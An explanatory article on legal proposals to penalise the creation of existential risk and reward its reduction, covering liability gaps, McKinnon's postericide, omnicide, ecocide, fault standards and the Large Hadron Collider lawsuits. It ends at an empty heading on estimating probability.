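# Penalising the creation of existential risk, and rewarding its reduction, under international law

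## Why ordinary law does not reach existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. Writers on the subject most often name nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Some lawyers, philosophers and forum writers want international law to punish people, companies or states that make such an outcome more likely, and to pay those that make it less likely. No such law exists. The argument for one starts from the fact that ordinary law mostly applies only after somebody has been hurt, and an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to bring a case and no court to hear it.

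### Existential and lesser catastrophes

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a policy report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, rates the seriousness of a risk by its scope (how many people it would affect), severity (how badly) and probability. Existential risks have the widest scope and the greatest severity, and they include disasters whose survivors could never rebuild. Among dangers of global scope, the report ranks depletion of the ozone layer as damaging, warming of 6°C as catastrophic, and an asteroid impact that wipes out humanity as fatal.

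Global catastrophic risk is a broader category than existential risk. Grant Wilson's 2013 law article, *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, repeats a rough threshold: an event that kills 10,000 people falls short, and one that kills 10 million qualifies. The 1918 influenza pandemic and both world wars qualify, and humanity recovered from all of them. Depending on its scale, a single hazard can be existential or only catastrophic. A Global Priorities Project report cites models in which a regional war with 100 nuclear weapons puts two billion people at risk of starvation, an unprecedented horror that would probably not end the species. In another model, 4,000 weapons cool the planet by about 8°C and stop food from growing for four or five years, perhaps leaving survivors in parts of Australia and New Zealand. The report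 stresses that all such modelling is very uncertain.

The distinction between existential and lesser catastrophes matters when drafting a law because claimants, insurers and judges remain after a lesser one. It also affects how bad the outcome is. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction would end a human history that might otherwise last another billion years. His comparison depends on the surviving 1% recovering; if they could not, the war that killed 99% would also be existential. People who give less weight to future generations will resist Parfit's ranking, but they can still want a law against killing everyone now alive.

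Penalties can only apply to human conduct, so a law on existential risk could address asteroids and supervolcanoes only through rewards. It might pay for detection or for food supplies that do not need sunlight.

### Liability that waits for harm

If a driver runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg, the cyclist can sue. She must show that the driver owed her reasonable care, that he failed to take it, that his failure broke her leg, and what losses she suffered. If she succeeds, the court orders him to pay compensation, which his insurer usually covers. This is harm-based liability, legal responsibility that arises only once someone has suffered an injury or a loss. Besides compensating the cyclist, it in theory makes drivers careful, because they expect to pay for the injuries they cause. If the car had narrowly missed her, she would have no claim for a broken leg, but the police might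 still charge the driver with dangerous driving. That is an endangerment offence, a crime that consists of creating a danger.

If a laboratory's engineered virus killed every human being, no one would be left to sue, to judge the case or to be sent to prison, and the laboratory's money would be worthless. Its managers can work this out in advance, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives them no reason to avoid that particular outcome.

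A hypothetical example shows how far legal liability can fall short of expected harm. Suppose a laboratory's experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, and a regulator values each life at $1 million. The loss would be $8 quadrillion, so the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $8 billion. The laboratory's expected legal bill for extinction is zero, because no court would survive to impose one. Even if a court did survive, it could collect no more than the laboratory owns. If the laboratory had $1 billion in assets, its expected bill would be $1,000. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court orders, and practically every defendant would be judgment-proof against a claim this large. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

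Suing before the catastrophe faces a different obstacle, because no one has yet been harmed. The best-documented attempts concern the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that the European physics laboratory CERN switched on in 2008. Critics feared that it might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert the Earth into more of the same matter. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop American involvement. As Wilson recounts, the court dismissed the case, and in 2010 an appeals court held that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a claim. He had shown at most "potential adverse consequences", but standing required a "credible threat of harm". Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint as unsubstantiated, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order without giving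 reasons.

The judges in the collider case may well have reached the right result, since physicists overwhelmingly thought the machine safe. The weak point is the standing test, which depends on how likely an injury is and takes no account of its size, so a claim about a one-in-a-million danger fails whether the danger threatens one person or everybody. Without the test, though, anyone with a frightening theory could tie up any laboratory in court. *Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson 2023), a doctoral thesis in law about the dispute, describes further barriers that would remain even if the claimants had standing. Perhaps only a small community of experts understands the science, which would leave the court dependent on the people whom the claimants want it to control. It may also be impossible to put a number on the risk.

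National law already holds people responsible for creating risk, even when no harm results. Regulators use licences and inspections to act before harm occurs, and criminal courts convict drunk drivers who hit nobody. But no law that applies in every country holds people responsible for endangering everyone. In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues that institutions governing dangers on this scale have to act well before those dangers arise.

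### Why people and states take too much of the risk

Self-preservation gives people some reason not to end the world, since they would die too. But a company director considering a dangerous project weighs the risk to her own life and her family's against the profit or discovery she stands to gain. She leaves out the other eight billion lives unless conscience or law makes her count them. Economists call a harm that falls on others an externality, and the usual remedy is to charge the person who causes it.

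States also have too little incentive to pay for safety. The Global Priorities Project describes the reduction of existential risk as a global public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it contributed. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the people now alive. The world as a whole should buy it, but a country with 4% of the world's population receives only $4 billion of the benefit and loses $6 billion if it pays alone. Each country therefore does better by free-riding, or waiting for another to act. The same report adds that this problem also arises between generations, because most of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot vote or offer to share the cost.

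Competition between countries makes the problem worse, because a country that restrains its own laboratories may lose them. Wilson gives the case of Richard Seed, an American physicist who hoped to be the first to clone a human being and threatened to move to Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. People are also unlikely to scale up their concern when a risk threatens the whole human species. In a 1992 study that the Global Priorities Project cites, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers barely differed, at $80, $78 and $88.

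States do sometimes overcome these incentives. The Montreal Protocol, which came into force in 1989, limits the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Nearly every state ratified it and did not free-ride, even without a central enforcer. The Global Priorities Project takes this as proof that countries can provide a global public good across generations, but concedes that many existential risks may be much harder to address. The proposals tend to include both penalties and payments because the externality argument supports penalising those who create risk, and the public-good argument points towards paying those who supply safety.

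### What international law already offers

International law binds states mostly by their own consent, and its rules on catastrophic danger are fragmented. Some treaties ban particular weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits producing or using biological weapons, but in *The Precipice* (2020) the philosopher Toby Ord put the convention's budget at $1.4 million and urged states to raise it to $80 million and add a power to investigate suspected breaches. A ban on weapons also does little about accidents in civilian laboratories.

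Environmental treaties come closer to covering accidents. The Convention on Biological Diversity requires its members to regulate the risks of modified organisms "as far as possible and appropriate". Wilson reads this as broad enough to cover a deadly engineered virus inside a laboratory, but finds that it prescribes no particular safety measure and has no means of enforcement. The convention's Cartagena Protocol deals mainly with organisms traded across borders. If a virus escapes, the Protocol requires the state to notify neighbours that might be affected, and it lets each government decide which risks are acceptable. The 2010 Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol does create liability for damage from modified organisms, but redress comes only after release. States also owe one another a general duty to prevent serious cross-border harm, though its effect depends on whether anyone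 can enforce it.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. According to the Global Priorities Project, prosecutors can charge only acts already carried out against an identifiable group, which rules out a risk to humanity until it is too late. The Statute also punishes attempts, but only attempts at one of the listed crimes, and a careless virologist does not intend any of them. Wilson reaches a similar result from the wording on crimes against humanity, which requires an attack "directed against" civilians. He concluded that scientists who make inheritable changes to human genes would probably not commit such a crime, because they mean to benefit people. The reasoning applies equally to most work that might raise the risk of extinction.

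### Fault levels and strict liability

A fault level is the state of mind that a law requires before it holds someone responsible. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and both may be absent when, for example, a virus escapes through a broken air filter. Other laws require less, and much of the disagreement among the proposals is about how much less.

- The director is negligent if she did not know about the filter but should have, because any competent director would have checked.
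- She is reckless if a technician warned her that the filter might fail and she carried on regardless.
- She acts with knowledge if she was practically certain that the virus would get out, even though she did not want it to.
- She acts with intention if the escape was her purpose.

Strict liability does not require fault, so she or the laboratory is liable for the escape even if she took every precaution. Legislators use it mainly to make people pay for damage caused by unusually dangerous activities. They seldom use it to imprison people, because most people think it unjust to imprison someone who is blameless.

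Whom a crime of creating existential risk would cover depends almost entirely on the mental state it requires. Very few people want humanity to die out, so a crime that requires intention would not apply to most laboratories, companies and governments. A recklessness standard would cover people who knew about a danger and accepted it, but it would also give people a motive to avoid finding out. A negligence standard would remove that motive, but it would punish people for failing to foresee things that specialists dispute.

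### How the idea developed

A 1997 declaration by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, was an early forerunner. It acknowledged a threat to humankind's existence and urged present generations to secure humankind's survival, but attached no penalty. The collider suits, which began in 2008, showed how courts would handle existential risk when no special law existed.

Wilson then proposed a special law. In December 2012 he published a short essay in *Emerging Technologies* on whether states should regulate such technologies internationally (Wilson 2012), followed in February 2013 by a piece written with Seth Baum in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum 2013). His full argument appeared in the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal* in 2013, where he observed that any country was "more or less free" to develop dangerous technologies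 without practical safeguards. He proposed a treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, with room for later inventions. A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and public representatives would set binding rules whenever the evidence gave reasonable grounds for concern. In some cases the developer would have to show that the risk was acceptable. An international court, or specialised science courts in each country, would hear disputes and consider minority scientific opinion.

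Wilson's list of tools for this expert body includes liability that would punish violators "whether or not their activities cause any harm". This is a risk-based penalty, a punishment or charge for raising the probability of a harm even if the harm never occurs. He gives it one clause in a long list and does not specify its size or the level of fault required. Elsewhere he recommends substantial fines for laboratories that break safety rules, and wants governments to pay for significant damage when they fail to regulate their facilities.

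In 2017 McKinnon argued for a new international offence of intentional or reckless conduct. The same year, the Global Priorities Project considered making it a crime against humanity to recklessly and negligently create a significant risk of extinction, but advised against pursuing this for the time being. Amending the Rome Statute would be difficult, and because important states had never ratified it, the amendment might not change the behaviour of those who take the largest risks. Ord's book brought the idea to a wider public in 2020. Its Appendix F recommends investigating whether to make "the deliberate or reckless imposition of human extinction risk" an international crime, but does not endorse doing so. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a narrower, separate convention on omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity.

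Other writers look for legal tools that do not depend on a prosecutor. Arvidsson proposes that a reviewing body check safety assessments for bias, neglect and faulty scientific work. The body could then judge whether an assessment is reliable without deciding which scientific theory is right or how probable the disaster is. The literature remains small, and *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* finds only a handful of studies on whether existing international law or the United Nations is fit for risks of this kind.

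The proposals for penalties and rewards fall into four families:

- A new international crime would let prosecutors charge individuals who endanger humanity, as with McKinnon's "postericide", conduct fit to bring the species near extinction.
- Duties on states would oblige governments to control dangerous activities, an obligation that Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive for artificial intelligence from the right to life and the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction.
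- Civil liability with insurance would charge companies while they can still pay, for instance through the extra damages that the law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to award when a smaller accident shows that a far larger one was possible.
- Fines that fund bounties would turn the offender's payment into a reward for whoever proves the offence, as in the economist Robin Hanson's scheme of fine-insured bounties.

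## Writing a crime of endangering humanity

A new international crime would affect individuals more severely than the other kinds of proposal, because a conviction could send a president or a company director to prison. Its drafters would have to decide which acts to forbid and what the accused must have known or intended, and explain why those acts are wrong before they have hurt anyone. McKinnon, who gives the most developed answer, defines the crime of postericide as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

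### What postericide forbids

McKinnon concludes that humanity is near extinction when an "extinction mechanism" is operating, meaning a process that would eliminate humanity if it continued, whether it killed people group by group or built up to a single final event. She finds that neither the number of people left nor the time left works as a test by itself. She imagines a future in which a benign AI manages human reproduction so reliably that a very small population is safe. Homo sapiens may once have numbered only 2,000 to 5,000, and a disease or an environmental disaster could easily have wiped the species out, yet its extinction was not imminent throughout that period. Someone commits postericide by creating an extinction mechanism or by making an existing one worse.

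A laboratory that released a highly contagious and lethal virus would create an extinction mechanism, and a government that abolished its emission limits might worsen one. People who drive to work and heat their homes would commit no crime, because McKinnon does not regard ordinary emissions as wrongful. She expects the criminal conduct to come from states and multinational companies. International courts try only individuals, so prosecutors would need principles for linking a leader to the group's actions.

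She offers two simplified examples. In the first, a narcissistic businessman with no political record becomes president of the United States. He believes climate change is a Chinese hoax and withdraws the country from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. China then withdraws too, the agreement remains in force but has no effect, and the world eventually warms by 7°C.

In the second example, a fossil-fuel company quietly pays for research into cooling the planet by spraying sunlight-reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere, a form of solar geoengineering. By 2100 the world has warmed by 4°C, and governments pay the company to start spraying. Temperatures stabilise within a decade, but countries keep emitting greenhouse gases almost as fast as before. Within 50 years a financial crash destroys the company and the spraying stops abruptly. The accumulated gases then drive warming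 to 7°C or more.

McKinnon does not say who would be guilty in either story, and a prosecutor would struggle to decide. The first depends partly on China's choice to leave. In the second, the people who funded the research might have died long before the crash, while the managers at the time did not choose to go bankrupt. A defendant could also dispute that warming on this scale threatens extinction. McKinnon thinks it would very likely bring down civilisation and leave humanity near extinction, but the Global Priorities Project placed 6°C of warming one rank below the fatal risks.

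### The drunk-driving model

McKinnon models the offence on drunk driving. Legislators have looked at how often drivers with different blood alcohol levels kill people, decided how much risk is acceptable, and set a limit. The prosecutor has to prove only that the driver exceeded the limit, not that she endangered anyone, so a court can convict her even if she steered perfectly on an empty road. Lawyers call such an offence inchoate because it is complete before any harm occurs. Similarly, a court trying a case of postericide would ask only whether the accused's conduct was of the prohibited type.

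The drunk-driving model is hard to apply to existential risk because a breath test measures alcohol, which is much easier to establish than danger. McKinnon would prohibit the type of conduct that creates or worsens an extinction mechanism, and a prosecutor cannot show that an act is of that type without showing that it was dangerous. To work like a drunk-driving law, a treaty would have to name substitutes for danger that an inspector can check. It might forbid growing a listed virus outside a laboratory with a specified level of containment, or spraying particles into the stratosphere without a funded plan for winding the programme down. Legislators can also set an alcohol limit from the records of thousands of crashes, whereas limits on existential risk would have to rest on theory and expert judgement. McKinnon adopts the philosopher Henry Shue's view that the precise probability of a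 massive loss stops mattering once it passes a minimal threshold.

Shue also requires that preventing the loss not cost too much, but McKinnon says she leaves aside the costs of prevention through criminal law. The omission matters because research that could produce a deadly virus may also produce vaccines, and a crime that frightened virologists out of the field could raise the risk it was meant to lower. She does acknowledge that the law might backfire by weakening an already fragile system of international courts, or by leading rich and powerful offenders to hide what they are doing, which would increase the danger.

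### The argument from human security

McKinnon does not base the crime on how bad extinction would be, though that is the obvious reason for punishing people who endanger humanity. She considers three accounts of why extinction would be bad. Humanity's survival might be valuable in itself, perhaps aesthetically. Extinction might destroy other valuable things, such as the future experiences and growth of knowledge that Parfit appealed to. Or the value of what people do now might depend on others living after them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler supports this last view by imagining someone who learns that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after her own death. Such a person might well see no point in looking for a cure for cancer, and lose interest in everyday pleasures too. McKinnon allows that some of these accounts may be true, but doubts that international criminal law extends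 to protecting beauty or the progress of philosophy.

She appeals instead to human security, which on the broad definition that the UN adopted in 1994 includes safety from hunger, disease, crime and repression. Security has to last, because freedom from violence today is worth little to someone who cannot expect it tomorrow. An institution that protects security therefore has to consider people who are not yet born. An extinction mechanism would damage the security of everyone alive while it operated, and would probably go on doing so. The people harmed would suffer kinds of injury that international criminal law already recognises. A government could accept this argument without taking a view on whether humanity ought to exist in a million years.

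McKinnon is reluctant to treat security as a right that each person holds against every other. If the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a real group, convinced most people and they freely chose to have no children, humanity would be near extinction within a century. They would also have broken a duty to procreate if individuals owed one another security. She avoids that result by following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who describes security as a public good on which people's rights depend.

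McKinnon's argument also conflicts with the philosopher Larry May's influential theory that an international crime must attack people as members of some group, such as an ethnic minority. A threat of extinction affects people because they are human, so May's theory would exclude postericide. McKinnon rejects the group requirement and prefers the account of Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman, for whom widespread violations of basic rights are enough, so that a crime threatening everyone could qualify.

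### Omnicide and ecocide

Omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, is a much narrower offence than postericide. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* distinguishes it from genocide and crimes against humanity. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a particular national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and someone who intends to kill everyone is not targeting a particular group. The paper argues that a separate convention is urgent because technologies with peaceful and destructive uses could soon allow many governments and private groups to each cause extinction on their own.

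Hardly any government would defend omnicide, which should make a convention easier to agree on. But a person who wants to kill everyone, himself included, has little reason to fear prison, so the convention would be useful mainly if it let police arrest people who were still gathering materials and obliged states to extradite them. It would not cover a general who launches nuclear weapons to destroy an enemy and starves the rest of the world as a side effect.

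Ecocide is the closest existing model for an international crime of endangerment. In June 2021 a panel of lawyers chaired by Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow published a definition for the International Criminal Court. It covers "unlawful or wanton acts" by people who know of a substantial likelihood that those acts will cause severe environmental damage that is also either widespread or long-term. The panel's deputy co-chair, Kate Mackintosh, in *200 Words to Save the Planet*, explains its terms:

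- Unlawful has no further definition. The panel left it open so that a prosecutor could rely on national law, where most firm environmental rules are found.
- Wanton means showing reckless disregard for damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits.
- Severe damage involves very serious harm to any element of the environment, and includes grave effects on human life or on natural, cultural or economic resources.
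- Widespread damage reaches beyond a limited area, crosses a national border, or affects a whole ecosystem, a whole species or a large number of people.
- Long-term damage is irreversible, or nature cannot repair it within a reasonable time.
- The environment means the Earth with its living things, ice, rock, water and air, as well as outer space.

The crime is complete when someone acts with the required knowledge, whether or not the damage follows. A prosecutor therefore does not have to prove that the act caused any damage. Mackintosh considers this especially important for climate change, to which so many people contribute. The requirement that the likely damage be severe is meant to exclude small contributors.

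McKinnon wrote that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment. She knew of offences, such as torture, that are defined by conduct rather than outcome, but of none that made creating a danger part of the crime. Mackintosh disagrees and says that other international crimes include liability for endangerment. The Rome Statute gives Mackintosh some support, because it makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage, whether or not the damage occurs. A peacetime crime based on a mere likelihood of damage would go considerably further, since this provision applies only in war and requires knowledge that the damage will follow.

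### Where ecocide stands in 2026

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed the panel's definition as an amendment to the Rome Statute in September 2024, and the Democratic Republic of Congo later supported it. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) lists Vanuatu's proposal alongside those of six other states. *The ongoing efforts to get ecocide recognized at the International Criminal Court* (Global Voices, November 2026) reported that the amendment was still pending. It needs a two-thirds majority in the Assembly, the Court's legislative body, and would then bind only the states that accepted it. Even if adopted, it might not take effect quickly. The amendment on the crime of aggression, the Court's most significant as of 2021 according to Mackintosh, took seven years to activate after states agreed the text.

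The Court is also under heavy political pressure. On 9 October 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on the whole institution. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) describes media reports that some member countries were considering concessions, such as curbing the Court's power over nationals of non-member states. The Assembly moved its 2026 session from New York to The Hague, and the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) lists American sanctions on Court officials and visa restrictions among the reasons. Governments considering whether to narrow the Court's reach are unlikely to add a fifth crime soon. Meanwhile, a December 2025 policy from the Court's prosecutor explains how to prosecute environmental damage under the Statute's four existing crimes, and does not address the ecocide proposal.

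National parliaments have moved faster. Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* page reports that Mauritius created a crime of ecocide in April 2026, with up to ten years in prison, and that Belgium's law came into force on 1 September. Croatia's government sent a bill to parliament later in September. The number of countries with such a law depends on what counts as an equivalent offence. Global Voices repeats the campaign's figure of twelve, while the Environmental Law Institute counts fourteen. The European Union's revised Environmental Crime Directive covers conduct "comparable to ecocide", and member states had until May 2026 to write it into their own law.

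Another route would avoid amending the Rome Statute. The International Union for Conservation of Nature wants to add "environmental destruction" to a planned convention on crimes against humanity, which would require states to prosecute such crimes in their own courts. Rohini Mehta's *Criminalising Catastrophe* (2026) calls the idea laudable but argues that it inherits structural barriers from the Rome Statute. One is the requirement of an attack on civilians, which Wilson thought would exclude well-meaning scientists. A company that recklessly risks damaging the climate is not obviously attacking civilians either.

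### Choosing the fault level

Judges at the Court have generally looked for evidence that the accused was virtually certain of the result when applying the Rome Statute's usual requirement of intent and knowledge. The Statute's drafters almost always rejected recklessness as a basis for liability. A crime of endangering humanity would therefore have to state a lower standard in its own text, and judges might still interpret it narrowly to protect defendants.

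The ecocide panel's definition requires knowledge only that damage is substantially likely, a standard less demanding than practical certainty and close to recklessness, but it would still not cover many existential risks. Suppose a laboratory director believes her experiment has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected toll is 80 million deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. Few judges would call 1% a substantial likelihood, so she would probably escape a charge of ecocide. To cover such cases, a drafter who borrowed the panel's text would need to lower the required likelihood as the possible damage rises.

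Recklessness can work this way, because whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how much is at stake as well as how likely the loss is. McKinnon, however, describes a reckless person as someone who is aware that the danger is impermissible and aware of the reasons against imposing it. The president in her first example may not qualify, because if he sincerely believes that climate change is a hoax, he is not aware of any danger. Many national courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge when someone suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. A similar rule would cover a director who told her technicians not to report on the air filters, but not the president if his belief is sincere.

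A negligence standard would cover the president, since a competent one would have listened to climate scientists. The Rome Statute already applies a similar standard to military commanders, who can be held responsible for atrocities that they should have known their troops were committing. In those cases, though, the troops have committed a recognised crime. If negligence were enough for postericide, a court could put someone who merely misjudged a disputed scientific question in the same category as people who commit genocide.

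Applied to four imaginary defendants, the definitions would probably give these results:

| Defendant | Omnicide | Postericide | Ecocide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cult that releases a virus to kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A director who knowingly takes a 1% risk of extinction | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A director who never thinks to check a faulty filter | No | No | No |
| A president who wrecks climate cooperation because he thinks warming is a hoax | No | Doubtful | Probably not |

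Recklessness, with a rule against deliberate ignorance, seems the best standard for a crime punishable by prison. A director who never checks her laboratory's filter is still dangerous, but a regulator can fine the laboratory or withdraw its licence without showing that she deserves to be treated as an international criminal.

### Whether risk without harm wrongs anyone

Suppose the reckless director runs her experiment and the virus never leaves the building. Eight billion people carry on as before, and it is hard to name anyone she has wronged. McKinnon's argument from human security does not fully answer this, because an extinction mechanism would damage people's security once it was operating, but the director only risked starting one. McKinnon can reply that the risk was bad because the result would have been bad, but she avoided that form of reasoning when she declined to derive the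 badness of near extinction from that of extinction. She also acknowledges, citing the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, that the principle behind it is open to dispute.

Two legal philosophers argue that risk affects the people exposed to it even if the feared outcome never happens. Claire Finkelstein argues that exposure to risk is a harm, because a person's welfare includes her prospects as well as what eventually happens to her. John Oberdiek thinks that risk reduces people's autonomy by taking away safe options. For example, someone who hides traps in a field removes safe paths across it, even for a walker who never steps on a trap.

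Both arguments are less persuasive for a small risk that passes unnoticed. If every exposure to risk is a harm, careful drivers harm every pedestrian they pass. Oberdiek's account fits extinction in one respect, since nobody can move out of its way. But a danger that affects every option equally leaves people's choices much as they were, and people who never hear of it will make the same plans.

A better reply is that criminal law does not require an injured victim. Few people object to punishing drunk drivers who hurt no one. The legal philosopher Antony Duff, on whom McKinnon draws, describes crimes as public wrongs for which offenders must answer to their community. For international crimes, that community is humanity. The director risked eight billion people's lives for her own purposes and without their consent, and she had done so as soon as she started the experiment, whatever the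 filter did afterwards. A director who made the same choice with worse luck would have killed everyone, but would not have acted any worse.

McKinnon distinguishes dangers to all humanity from the reciprocal risks of ordinary life, so the argument does not condemn every risk. Drivers endanger one another and all benefit from the roads, whereas most people impose no comparable danger on the laboratory and may get nothing from its work. Duff's approach also does not rely entirely on the claims of people who do not yet exist. McKinnon thinks that the director is answerable to future generations, but also that people alive today owe it to one another to preserve just institutions for those who come later. Someone who doubts that future people have rights could accept this second obligation and still support making the director's conduct a crime.

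### Defining the crime in advance

A court should punish people only for conduct that the law already defined as criminal when they acted. The Rome Statute includes this principle, and requires judges to read definitions strictly and resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused. A virologist cannot tell from a ban on conduct "fit to bring about" near extinction which experiments she may perform. The definition of ecocide is more detailed, but has attracted a similar complaint. *Ecocide Question* (Killean, Lentz and colleagues, 2026), a debate among specialists, discusses whether it is too broad and too vague. For example, judges would have to decide when damage is "clearly excessive", and people may reasonably disagree about how much damage a dam or a mine is worth.

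Atrocities are often unprecedented, so a precise definition that lists every forbidden act will omit the next one. *Eichmann's Mistake* (2020), a law article named after the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, argues that prosecutors should remain free to bring charges that depart from precedent, and that courts should in return accept a defence of mistake of law from people who could not reasonably have recognised that their conduct was criminal. One of its three hypothetical cases concerns individuals responsible for the enormous risks of climate change. Allowing the defence would be fairer to the first people charged with postericide. But more defendants could use it if the offence were vague, so a broad definition might produce few convictions until judges had clarified it.

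A treaty could also make the crime clearer by listing prohibited acts, as the drunk-driving model requires anyway, and letting an expert body update the list. It could also follow the "unlawful" part of the ecocide definition and punish breaches of existing safety laws, which a defendant can look up. But countries with weak laws would then become attractive places for dangerous work. The ecocide panel added "wanton" acts partly because national laws differ so much.

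A notice system would be more flexible. An expert body like the one Wilson proposed could publish a finding that an activity endangers humanity and specify the necessary safeguards. Only people who carried on without those safeguards would commit the crime. The notice would give them fair warning and help a prosecutor prove that they knew of the danger. But whoever first tried something new and dangerous would commit no offence, and for some existential risks a single attempt could be enough to cause the catastrophe.

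## Proving that an act raised the risk

Whatever conduct a treaty forbids, someone will have to convince a court or regulator that the accused made human extinction more likely. This is hard to prove because there are no past human extinctions to use as evidence, and the act may have harmed nobody. The closest cases so far are the lawsuits against particle colliders, and every reported suit failed before a judge had assessed the physics.

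### The collider cases

In their March 2008 Hawaii suit over the Large Hadron Collider, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner alleged that, besides strangelets and black holes, the machine might create a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole) that would set off a runaway reaction. They conceded that physicists had competing theories about the collisions, but argued that nobody had fully refuted the dangerous ones and that the safety reviews contained basic errors.

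The claimants could not sue under American law for endangering the planet, so they relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before they take it. Two agencies had helped pay for the collider without producing such a study, and the claimants wanted it halted until the agencies produced one.

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case without deciding whether the Large Hadron Collider was dangerous. She considered only how much the United States had contributed to the project and how much control it had over it. The agencies had contributed $531 million towards a construction cost of $5.84 billion, or about 9%, and an earlier court had found 10% too little to make a project federal. The United States also had no vote on CERN's council. She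 therefore held that there was no major federal action and she had no jurisdiction. She wrote that the debate concerned more people than just physicists, but that Congress had not passed the National Environmental Policy Act so that federal courts could settle it.

The judges who rejected Wagner's appeal found no credible threat of harm. They also reasoned that if the Earth were destroyed, the agencies' failure to write an environmental study would not be the cause, and that an order against the agencies would not stop CERN, which ran the collider and was not a party to the case. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) includes the full ruling.

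Winning might have done little more than delay the collider. Arvidsson points out that the statute requires a study but not a safe result, so the agencies could have complied by repeating that the collider was harmless.

The German case came closer to addressing proof. The claimant argued that the constitutional right to life obliged Germany to protect people from CERN's experiments. According to a summary that Arvidsson quotes, the court did not rule out that reading of the constitution, but expected the claimant at least to try to rebut the majority view with arguments from natural science. It also found the government's prior risk assessment sufficient. Requiring claimants to engage with the majority view is a sensible way to screen out cranks. In a new field, though, most of the specialists who hold that view may work for the people taking the risk.

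Courts have sometimes blocked an activity because of a small risk of disaster. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, describes a 1946 dispute in which a Kentucky railway tried to stop a coal company from removing the underground pillars that held up a mountainside. Equal numbers of experts testified for each side. The trial judge refused to order a halt because a landslide would kill someone only if it coincided with a passing train. The appeal court reversed him, saying it would not "gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The precedent is encouraging for anyone who wants courts to act on small risks, but a landslide is easier for judges to picture than the black hole calculations in the Hawaii case, which no judge there could have checked.

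### What stands in a judge's way

Johnson works through what would have happened if a judge had reached the merits. Under one American test, a claimant can get a temporary order by raising "serious questions" and showing that refusing the order would cause far more hardship than granting it. Shutting down the collider would have idled thousands of people and delayed discoveries for years, but the loss of the Earth easily outweighs that. The outcome therefore depends on whether the questions are serious, which a judge might have to consider at a hearing ten days after the suit begins. John Ellis of CERN seemed to think the main safety paper might be too difficult even for well-educated physicists from other specialities.

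Expert witnesses would not have solved the problem. American judges can screen scientific testimony by asking whether the witness followed the scientific method, without deciding who is right. But the critics' theories could be confirmed only by an experiment that destroyed the world. If the judge excluded testimony about untestable physics, she would have nothing left to base a decision on.

Arvidsson adds that the dispute had hardly any disinterested experts. A personal stake can affect even an honest expert's judgement. The physicists who understood the collider best wanted to see its results, and CERN's employees carried out much of the safety review. Their critics believed their own lives were in danger.

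The physicists also avoided publishing a probability. Arvidsson reports Johnson's observation that three successive documents described the danger as insignificant, then inconceivable, then impossible. A published number would have led to an awkward discussion about what chance of destroying the world is acceptable. Without one, a judge had no figure for the risk to weigh against the benefits, which the physicists did not quantify either.

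Even when a probability is available, the calculation can break down if the loss is infinite. Johnson calculates the expected loss by multiplying the probability of the disaster by the loss it would cause. With an infinite loss, he puts the result at zero if the probability is exactly zero, but even a one-in-a-trillion probability makes it infinite, and no scientific benefit could justify the experiment. A defendant would have to prove that disaster was impossible, which no scientist can do.

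A related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block almost any activity by alleging a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recommends considering who is raising the concern, and adds that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

If the loss is treated as finite, a small chance of it no longer counts as infinitely bad. The physicist Francesco Calogero, whom Arvidsson cites, would probably have approved a worthwhile experiment if he had a reliable guarantee that its annual chance of ultimate catastrophe was below one in a trillion. With eight billion people alive, that limit amounts to an average of one death every 125 years. Someone who also counts future generations would want a lower limit, but it could still be above zero.

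### Estimating the probability

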